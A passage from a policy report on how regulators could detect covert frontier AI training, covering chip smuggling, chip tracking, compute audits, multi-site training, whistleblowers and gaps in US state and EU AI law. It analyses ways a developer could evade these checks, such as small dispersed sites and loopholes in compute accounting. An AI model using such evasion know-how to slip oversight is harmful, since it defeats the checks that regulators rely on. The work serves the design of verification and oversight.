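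In one respect, hidden cryptocurrency mining should be easier to notice than hidden training. Miners earn nothing unless they send their answers to a public network, so anyone can estimate how much mining is happening worldwide, though not where. A company training a model in secret sends nothing to anyone, so outsiders would have no similar total to compare with the computing they can account for.

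In other respects, mining is easier to hide than training. Mining machines can work almost independently, so a mine can be small, whereas chips training a single model have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier when they are close together. A government that feared a forbidden model would also presumably look harder for it than for one more Bitcoin mine. The Chinese experience is therefore weak evidence about the chance of finding a frontier training run, but better evidence that a ban and a large electricity bill are not enough by themselves to expose hidden computing.

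### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would rather keep track of AI chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. They give three reasons:

1. **Secret sites may be too hard to find.** If small sites can work together on one run, each may be too inconspicuous for power records or images to reveal it.
2. **The chips are what the rule is about.** A rule that covered every data centre above 5 megawatts would take in hundreds or thousands of sites. Most would have no AI chips, and some would run secret government networks that no state wants inspectors to see.
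3. **Few factories make the chips.** Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count each one at the start of its life.

Inspectors would need to know where each chip is. They could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Alternatively, they could work out a chip's rough location by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world, since a quick reply means the chip must be near the server that sent the signal. Current chips would need better protection against tampering before inspectors could trust this method.

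Records of AI chip sales could show whether a company has enough chips for a frontier training run, which an electricity bill can't. They would not show what the company was doing with the chips. They also need to cover rentals, because a sale to Microsoft does not reveal that OpenAI is using the chips.

American export controls test how easily chips can disappear. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been evading the restrictions. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

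Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total compute. The chips went to many buyers, but a single developer with all of them would have needed about 16 days to match the chip-hours used to train Grok 4.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first counts chips that went missing on their way to lawful buyers. Indictments and news reports allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or disappeared. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at about 530,000. The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by how many chips each one sold. Adding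 an allowance for chips that bypassed the dealers brought this estimate to about 700,000.

The first estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI's central assumption was 25%, but it thought anything from 10% to 80% was plausible. For every 100,000 H100-equivalents detected, the total smuggled would be 400,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1 million at 10%, and 125,000 at 80%.

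Using that 25% as evidence of how often hidden chips are found would be circular, because Epoch AI chose it partly based on detection rates for other offences, including tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The fraud figure matches the best estimate by Dyck and colleagues. The dealers' sales are a partly independent check and suggest that a lot of smuggling went undetected, but the number of dealers and their sales are also uncertain.

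The individual cases show what kinds of records reveal missing chips:

- **Stock checks.** Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at its sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The 50,000 or so that were missing may or may not have gone to China.
- **Customs figures.** China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Like the first CFC-11 study, it suggests a violation without identifying who committed it.
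- **Inspections of cargo.** In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened 72 servers that were passing through Kuala Lumpur's airport as computer parts. They found AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).
- **Public documents.** The research group C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and 56 restricted chips at Chinese universities and research institutes. It says these findings "almost certainly understate" the problem, and they are indeed tiny beside Epoch AI's estimate.

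This record doesn't refute Scher and Thiergart's proposal, because they say it depends on preventing smuggling, and the export controls have not done what they recommend. C4ADS argues that meaningful checks after a sale are still needed. American investigators can't inspect buildings in China, where it is legal to resell the chips. But a government looking for a covert project by a company on its own territory could demand to see every chip the company had bought.

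But tracking has to be very thorough. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled chips was about 3% of the world's AI compute, which implies a total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If trackers had accounted for 99% of that, the missing 1% would have been 220,000, enough for a run twice the size of the one in the power calculation. The stock is also growing fast. Epoch AI reports that new computing capacity is doubling every nine months, and that one supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The run in the power calculation would need about 100,000, or 5% of that shipment. Still, a covert developer would have to obtain a large share of the missing chips, and buying so many could attract attention.

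### Accounting for what known chips do

A large AI company could train a forbidden model on some of its lawful chips, so it may not need any that are unaccounted for. Inspectors would then know where the chips were but would still need to find out what the company was using them for.

Compute accounting works like a financial audit. The company declares what its chips have done over some period, inspectors check the declaration, and then they subtract:

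*unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours available − chip-hours of verified lawful work*

If the unexplained remainder is too small for a forbidden run, the company can't have carried one out on those chips.

Inspectors must account for more of a site's work if the rule bans smaller training runs. A site with 100,000 H100s can supply 240 million chip-hours in 100 days, almost as many as Grok 4's training took. If inspectors can verify 90% of the work, the unverified 24 million chip-hours are only about a tenth of what a run like Grok 4's needs. But the draft treaty bans runs above 10^24 operations, and a run of that size takes only about 270,000 chip-hours. To rule out a run that small, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.1% of the site's work.

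A training run is also easier to hide at a larger company. A run like Grok 4's would have taken only about 6% of OpenAI's capacity, so an audit that left 10% of the company's computing unexplained could miss the whole run. The same audit would rule out such a run at the smaller site.

Inspectors can check the declaration by choosing some of the declared jobs, rerunning portions of them in a data centre that both sides trust, and comparing the results. A match shows that a job was real, but not that the company declared every job. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest using power meters and similar sensors to estimate how much work the chips did in total. If the declared jobs add up to much less, the company may have run jobs it did not declare.

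A given amount of electricity doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful computation. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, for example, and Berg and Ho assume that they achieve only about 40% of their theoretical speed. Suppose inspectors know only that an honest company would achieve between 30% and 40%. A job that would fill the chips' time at 30% would need only three quarters of that time at 40%, so the inspectors could not rule out that a quarter of the capacity had gone to something else. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to find better ways to predict a job's speed and power use.

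Another option is to make training impractical on chips that a company says it uses only to serve customers. Chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while a group answering questions sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips so that they can answer questions but not train a model together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any of the company's code. The limit would not help where a company also trains permitted models, because training those requires fast connections too.

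Much of the equipment for compute accounting doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that companies or states could get around it until researchers have developed and tested it much further. But their work mainly concerns rival states that won't show each other their secrets. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology. A government can give its inspectors far more access to a company than another country would allow. Inspectors who can read the code and question the staff may not need a sensor to find out which job was running.

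Compute accounting is the physical check best suited to finding a covert project inside an established AI company, because power records, satellite images and chip sales would all look normal for a business of that size. But auditing compute requires a law that lets inspectors in, whereas researchers can study satellite images and customs figures without the company's permission.

### Training across many sites, with fewer chips

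Physical checks work best when a run takes place at one enormous site, but developers have already moved away from that. Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centres, and Scher and Thiergart expect training across more distant sites to become feasible at a cost a determined state would accept. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, too little to stand out among the world's data centres.

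The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff wrote the draft treaty, looked for weaknesses in it and concluded that it did not deal adequately with this possibility. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a stricter definition of which groups of chips owners must register. MIRI estimates that this would nearly double the cost of a hidden run and force the developer to use five times as many sites. It adds that governments would locate most existing chips when the treaty began, that any of the many technicians the project would need might report it, and that an inspection of one site might lead to the others.

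MIRI considers it "highly unlikely" that such a project could stay secret. That may be too confident. MIRI is judging its own proposal, and it assumes that governments have already found nearly all the chips, which the smuggling figures suggest would be difficult. MIRI is right, though, that each additional site adds to the risk of discovery. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding any given site, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one of 20. If the sites are inconspicuous enough to cut the chance to 1% each, the 64% falls to 18%. Spreading a run across more sites therefore helps the developer only if it makes each site much harder to find.

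Improving technology makes every site harder to find. The computation needed for a given level of ability falls roughly threefold each year, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed by a factor of about 23 in two years. A model that needs 130 megawatts to train today would then need less than 6.

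But that model would no longer be at the frontier. Large developers can use the improvements too, and those with the most chips can generally still train the most capable models. So if a rule is meant to stop any company from secretly getting far ahead, inspectors can concentrate on the largest owners of chips. If it is meant to keep every model below a fixed level of ability, they will have to watch smaller sites each year. Scher and Thiergart think the second case is more likely.

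## Employees, defectors and informants

Even if a company disguises its power use and chip purchases, it needs people to train a model, and any of them might tell someone. Employees exposed 17% of the American corporate frauds that management did not itself reveal, more than any other group, but most of those frauds involved false accounts. The illegal dumping of oily waste at sea is a closer precedent for covert training, because it happens out of sight and the cargo customers receive gives no evidence of it.

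### How crews expose dumping at sea

A ship's engine room produces oily water and sludge. The crew must pass the water through a separator that removes the oil, or burn the sludge, and must note each disposal in an oil record book. Dishonest engineers use a "magic pipe", a detachable pipe or hose that carries the waste around the separator and into the sea. They hide the pipe before the ship reaches port and falsify the record book to account for the missing waste.

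The United States can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping in international waters. But it can bring charges if the crew files false paperwork or lies to investigators in an American port, as the Center for Public Integrity explains. The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships also lets a court pay up to half the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction.

In March 2010, a Coast Guard inspector boarded the cargo ship *Chem Faros* in North Carolina, and an engine crew member quietly handed him a note. It said the ship was discharging waste through a five-metre "magic pipe", which was in the workshop. Investigators found that the crew had used it at least ten times in six months. The owner pleaded guilty and paid an $850,000 fine. The following year, an engineer on another ship gave investigators in Baltimore a phone with 300 pictures of the dumping and the equipment. In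 the largest case, in 2007, twelve crew members received $437,500 each after the tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group agreed to pay $37 million.

Lawyers at Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a firm that represents whistleblowers, reviewed 100 successful prosecutions under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS) from 1993 to 2017 and credited whistleblowers in 76 of them. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) reports that 206 informants in these cases shared more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) reports an earlier Justice Department figure of just over half. The two figures may cover different years, or the lawyers may have credited whistleblowers more freely. The lawyers campaign for such rewards, so they had an interest in a high figure.

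The review covers only violations that were prosecuted, and other records of exposed wrongdoing have a similar limit. If crews had broken the law 5,000 times for every 100 prosecutions, informants would have exposed only about 1.5% of the violations. John Cruden, a former senior official in the Justice Department's environment division, told the Center for Public Integrity that prosecutors were probably seeing only "part of the iceberg". He also defended the use of informants, asking "how else would you know?" Informants' high share of prosecutions may therefore partly reflect how little anyone else can see.

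### Would the same thing work for AI staff?

Informing works on ships because crew members see the dumping, can photograph it, soon reach a foreign port where officials want to hear about it, and may be paid for reporting it.

Training a forbidden model looks much the same as training a permitted one, so an engineer may not know that the company left the run out of its declaration. A sailor who sees sludge pouring out of a hose at night, by contrast, knows that something is wrong. Violations are easier to recognize under a ban on runs above a certain size, because anyone who knows the run's size knows that it is illegal. Under a duty to declare, they would also need to know what the company told the regulator, and only a few lawyers and executives may know that.

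The number of people who work on a model overstates the number who could report a violation, because some may not know about it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, by Baker and colleagues' count, and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report would be 94% if all 287 knew, but 18% if only 20 did.

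Employees don't decide independently whether to speak up, because they share the same managers, the same fears and often the same excuses. Many people at Volkswagen knew about the emissions defeat device, but nobody told American regulators for almost nine years.

A covert training run has no equivalent of a ship's magic pipe, but it does produce records of which chips worked on which job and for how long. A copy of those records would give inspectors something definite to look for, as the note on the *Chem Faros* did. But copying files from a well-guarded computer system usually leaves a record of who copied them, and the company could call it theft. A sailor who takes photos with a phone runs less risk of that kind. Inspectors would also need the power to enter the data centre and examine the original records before anyone deleted them.

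The port may be the hardest part to replace. Officials from a country with no stake in the shipowner's success routinely come aboard and meet the crew. In Baltimore, one sailor told a visiting minister about "monkey business in the engine room," and the minister called the Coast Guard. An AI researcher can contact a regulator at any time but has to take the first step, and the regulator's government may want the company to win. Going to a foreign government instead could look like spying.

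A reward of $160,000 is probably several years' pay for an ordinary seaman, but an AI researcher may own company shares worth millions, and reporting the company could make them worth much less. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His case suggests that a reward for AI staff would have to be very large to matter, but also that some people will speak out even when they could lose a lot of money. Some of the sailors also seem to have had motives other than money. One kept a secret journal because dumping so close to the New England shore upset him.

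Rewards can also delay a report. Maritime Professional complains that some crew members gather evidence for months and wait for an American port while the pollution continues. In one case, the ship called at 16 ports in eight months and the company's superintendents visited four times, but the informant did not report the pollution on any of those occasions. This is the industry's side, and a sailor might have good reasons not to trust a superintendent. Still, an eight-month delay would outlast most training runs. A report that late could lead inspectors to the finished model but could not prevent its training.

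### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows what can happen when only the first of these conditions holds. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of such weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon afterwards, its leaders set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that worked on turning plague, smallpox and other diseases into weapons. Biopreparat made some ordinary medical products as cover but never sold a weapon.

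About 30,000 people worked in the Soviet programme. If each had had even a one in a thousand chance of telling a foreign government, the expected number of informants would have been about 30. Yet the programme's scale stayed largely hidden for some 15 years. Western intelligence agencies had long suspected the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and had satellite images of several sites, but the buildings could have belonged to a drug company.

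That changed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a network of institutes far larger than Western governments had thought. Biopreparat's deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), moved to the United States in 1992, and he confirmed Pasechnik's account and added to it. By then Britain and the United States had privately confronted the Soviet leadership and sent inspectors to some of the sites, where their hosts hid what they could.

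Biopreparat's managers kept the secret partly by limiting what people knew. Many scientists worked on one small piece of the project and had a cover story for it. Staff also heard that the Americans had a secret programme of their own, which made the work seem defensive. Alibek later wrote that he had believed this. An AI company could use both methods. It could tell employees that a rival was doing the same thing, and they might readily believe it.

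Biopreparat is better evidence about a company that its government protects than about one hiding from its government. A company on its own can't close a country's borders or read everyone's letters, and its employees can resign. Pasechnik needed permission to travel to Paris, where he defected, but an engineer in California could report covert training with a phone call.

In April 1979, ten years before Pasechnik defected, an anthrax accident killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military microbiology plant. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. When the news reached the West, American officials suspected that spores had leaked from the plant, and in March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation.

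Outsiders could be fairly sure at the time that anthrax had broken out near a suspicious building, but they couldn't establish the cause. People do catch anthrax from infected meat, and a number of American scientists found that explanation credible when Soviet doctors presented it in the United States in 1988. Proof of a leak would not have settled the legal question either, because the convention allows countries to keep small quantities of germs for protective research. The plant also belonged to the army, so the outbreak gave no sign that Biopreparat's institutes were doing anything wrong.

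The cause became clear only after the Soviet Union collapsed. A team led by Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had earlier thought the meat story plausible, worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Physical evidence had also survived because two local pathologists disobeyed orders and hid tissue samples from the autopsies until it was safe to produce them. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the spores.

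### Measures proposed for AI agreements

Baker and colleagues propose three ways to obtain information from people. Two are meant to give those people what sailors get from a port call. The proposals concern agreements between states, but most would also suit a national regulator.

The first is a formal whistleblower programme. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to an office that the inspectors control, where the developer can't listen in. All visits would last the same time so that nobody stood out by staying longer. An employee could check what the developer had declared about that employee's work. In the low-technology version, the employee uses a single computer in a room watched by a representative of each side. Neither representative can see the screen, so the inspectors don't learn the developer's secrets and the developer doesn't learn what the employee looked at.

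An engineer may not know that a training run is undeclared. If engineers can read the declaration, someone who spent the spring on a large run can see that it is missing, even if they had never suspected it.

A company might respond by leaving the accomplices off the list or sending impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, or ask visitors questions that only a specialist could answer. They could not see everyone, because suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business employ around 100,000 people each. Financial rewards might also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when independent evidence confirms a report. They mainly doubt whether any of this would work against a small, loyal group that had agreed to lie.

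Who could report a run depends on where it takes place. For a secret data centre, Baker and colleagues list builders, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and people in finance and procurement. For a secret run in a known data centre, the list shrinks to the researchers, the managers who ordered it, the people who operate the computers and anyone who helps deceive the monitoring equipment. Satellite images and power records are also least likely to reveal a run in a known data centre.

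Interviews, the second proposal, can catch people who have no intention of reporting anything. Inspectors would ask many employees the same narrow set of questions and look for inconsistent answers. A group can rehearse its answers, though, especially a small one. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence agencies could also recruit informants, intercept messages or break into computers, all without the developer's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from such agencies. But spying creates more hostility than interviews do, and other countries can't easily check an agency's findings. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of spying unclear. Inside its own country, a government would more likely use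 the police and a search warrant, which requires some initial evidence.

All three methods weaken as AI takes over the work of AI engineers, because there are fewer people to ask. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including executives and the staff who build and maintain data centres. They also suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would know about the violation and could report it.

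The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* relies even more on people, because it would restrict research as well as training. It would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check for research that uses too few chips to detect any other way.

### Protection and rewards in current law

Covert training breaks a rule by definition, which gives someone who reports it an advantage over most AI whistleblowers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. Protection for someone who reports covert training still depends on which rule the training breaks, where the employee works and what kind of contract they have.

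The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, protections for private employees cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings mostly fall outside them. State laws vary, and most protect only reports of legal violations.

California's SB 53, an AI safety law passed in 2025, protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. When a catastrophic risk involves no breach, the law protects only "covered employees", whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who stumbled on a secret training run could probably not show a risk that large, so their protection would depend largely on whether the run broke one of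 SB 53's own requirements.

Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That may exclude some of the technicians who look after rented chips. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments for narrowing who qualifies.

European protection is broader. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general ban on retaliating against whistleblowers has covered reports of AI Act breaches, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The ban also protects contractors and suppliers, although artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. People with a professional connection to a developer can anonymously send documents and answer follow-up questions through the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower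 Tool*.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but added contractors. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals that August.

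Retaliation is hard to prove under any of these laws. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and employees considering speaking out may conclude that doing so would put their jobs at risk.

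Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward. The nearest equivalent to the shipping law is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would give people who report illegal exports of AI chips 10 to 30% of any resulting penalty, according to Lawfare. A $100 million penalty would earn an informant $10 million to $30 million, which might tempt even a well-paid engineer. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House of Representatives, according to *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds.

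The bill copies a Securities and Exchange Commission programme that IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits with helping to produce more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. The bill's supporters hope to hear about smuggling sooner. In one case that Lawfare describes, TSMC reported a violation only after an outside firm, TechInsights, alerted it, and by then millions of chips had gone to China.

A reward for reporting smuggled chips would help against a covert project that depended on them, but not against a company that trained a forbidden model on chips it had bought lawfully.

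### What silence can reveal

Staff can also reveal a project without telling anyone about it, when they stop publishing. Early in 1942, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh. He wanted to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery he had helped make about fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. He found no response. The leading American physicists in the field had stopped publishing on fission, and Flyorov concluded that they were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging that the Soviet Union build one too.

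He was right about the Americans, who had agreed among themselves to keep such work out of the journals. But his letter may have had less influence than the story suggests, because Soviet spies in Britain had already reported on bomb research there in 1941.

When a whole group of physicists stopped publishing at about the same time, their silence was informative because physicists normally published everything. Leading AI companies already say little about how they train their models, so a little more silence would hardly stand out. Changes in what particular people do might be more useful evidence. A company's best-known pre-training specialists might disappear from its public models' contributor lists while remaining on its payroll, or the company might keep hiring such specialists without announcing any work for them.

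All of this could be innocent. People change jobs within a company, and any developer hides its next product from competitors. But inspectors who can interview only some of a company's staff could reasonably begin with those specialists.

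## Laws that apply before anything is sold

An engineer who wants to report a secret training run needs a law that the run has broken. Product law often doesn't help, because it usually applies when something goes on sale. A carmaker needs a certificate to sell a car, but not to build a prototype and drive it on its own test track. This makes sense for cars, since a dirty engine does little harm there. But a company can use an AI model on a huge scale without letting anyone else have it. If AI law also starts at the sale, a company that never sells its model avoids both the legal duty and outside testing.

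Some dangerous industries have rules that apply long before anything is sold. Kwon and Casper give two American examples. Government inspectors work inside nuclear plants and see monitoring data in real time, and drug companies must send the FDA their trial plans before they begin testing.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. They found three gaps in how these rules treat internal deployment.

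The first problem is that the scope is unclear. For instance, California and New York expect a large developer to review its safety measures before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". The word could refer to hours of use, the number of staff or how much the company relies on the results.

Assessments also go out of date. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be much more capable, but the company decides for itself whether any of the changes was large enough to report.

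The third gap, a lack of information, matters most for covert training. Internal deployment gives regulators almost none of the signals that a release does. Kwon and Casper say it gives none, but OpenAI's agents did leave traces on a German wiki.

Without signals, a regulator may be unable to find out whether a law covers a company. It can demand information only from companies that the law covers, but coverage depends on facts, such as how much compute a company has used, that the regulator can't demand until it knows the company is covered. The federal bill's power to demand code, data and weights has this problem. The bill would also forbid developers from deploying a model without complying, but it counts a model as deployed only once it leaves the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could break this law for years and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release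 would reveal the violation.

### What the laws now require

The law has changed since that analysis. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois passed its own law, SB 315, in July, and the EU began enforcing its rules on AI models in August.

| Law | What triggers the duties | What the developer must report about a model it keeps | Who receives the reports | Who checks them |
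|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Training with more than 10^26 operations and, for most duties, revenue above $500 million | Summaries of risk assessments on internal use every three months, and critical safety incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | No independent auditor |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and a statement identifying the company before it develops a model | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No independent auditor |
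| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same as California | The same as New York | The state's emergency management agency and, for incidents, also the attorney general | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Putting a model on the EU market and probably some internal use in the EU | Notice that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a safety framework and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |

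### The American states

The three state laws share much of their wording. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so the law can apply long before a sale. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100s about 11 days, at the rate implied by the draft treaty's figures. Grok 4's training was well above the threshold, while DeepSeek-V3's used only about a thirtieth of it. If training methods keep improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match Grok 4 in 2027 with a run close to the threshold, and soon afterwards with a run too small to make it a frontier developer.

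Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. A company that sells nothing may have no revenue. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, but investment isn't revenue. Unless affiliates or other income put such a company over the threshold, it would not need a safety framework, quarterly summaries or, in Illinois, an audit. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) notes that the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence because the company has never released a model. The state laws do little to change that, because most of their duties depend on revenue even though the laws can apply before a company sells anything.

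A large developer with products on the market can't avoid the laws this way, but the statement it must file before developing a frontier model in New York contains little about its work. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the company to list its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models or training runs. A company that has filed can therefore start another run the next day without telling anyone. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $100,000 over a 100-day run, which is about 0.02% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

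New York's act also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company trained in Tennessee and used only in California.

The quarterly summaries cover "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from a model's internal use, not its training, and the regulator receives them without the underlying test results. A company that never assessed its secret model would have nothing to summarise. It would probably be breaking its own published safety framework, which the law requires it to follow, but the regulator would not know the model existed.

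The incident rules are also narrow. A critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a developer might not have to report a similar accident.

None of the three states requires a developer to declare a training run. A company that had filed its statement could train a model in secret without breaking any of these laws. It would break them only later, for example by misleading the state about the risks of using the model.

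New York may be able to close this gap without a new act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the Department of Financial Services can consider additional reporting requirements. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions in California's law each year. In doing so, it must consider whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a company.

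### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires outside audits. New York's bill originally did too, but legislators removed the requirement. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a shift from companies' own reports to independent verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor all the material "reasonably necessary" for the job, though it can insist that the auditor read it on site and take no copies. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied and on how good its internal controls are. The company then publishes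 a redacted version of the report within 30 days.

This audit is a serious check on whether a developer keeps the commitments in its safety framework, but it isn't a search for undeclared models. The auditor has to judge compliance with one section of the act, which covers the framework, the public reports and the quarterly summaries but doesn't mention accounting for the company's chips. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. An auditor could still find a secret model by chance while checking the internal controls, and anyone hiding one would have to prepare for the audit every year.

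A developer that fails to have the audit or submit a required report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A company that used a secret model for two years and sent Illinois eight misleading summaries would owe at most $22 million if each summary counted as one violation. That is less than 5% of what Grok 4 cost to train.

### The European Union

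The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Kwon and Casper think these duties can also apply to internal use. The act covers an AI system that a company puts into service "for own use", and the preamble treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The preamble exempts some models with purely internal uses, but states that those posing "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, should always be subject to the rules. Nobody has tested this reading. It also seems to require some use in the EU, so the act probably wouldn't cover a company that trained and used a model only in California.

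Where the act does apply, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. This duty can arise during training. The developer must also keep a technical file on the model, which the AI Office can request. The file must include the compute used, the training time and the energy consumed.

The Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet the act's safety duties. Its signatories, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results is due only when the model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for an internal model, the AI Office mainly sees a general description of the company's safety process.

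The AI Office has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order a company to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that it can commission independent evaluations that include a model's source code. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. The European Commission (2026) still calls informal discussions with developers its "first tool of choice".

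These powers work well once officials know which model to ask about. None of them lets officials enter a data centre to see what is running. The maximum fine also depends on turnover. It is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, but only €15 million for a company with none.

### A federal framework that depends on a planned release

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report planned and ongoing training of the most powerful models, and the location and size of their largest computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

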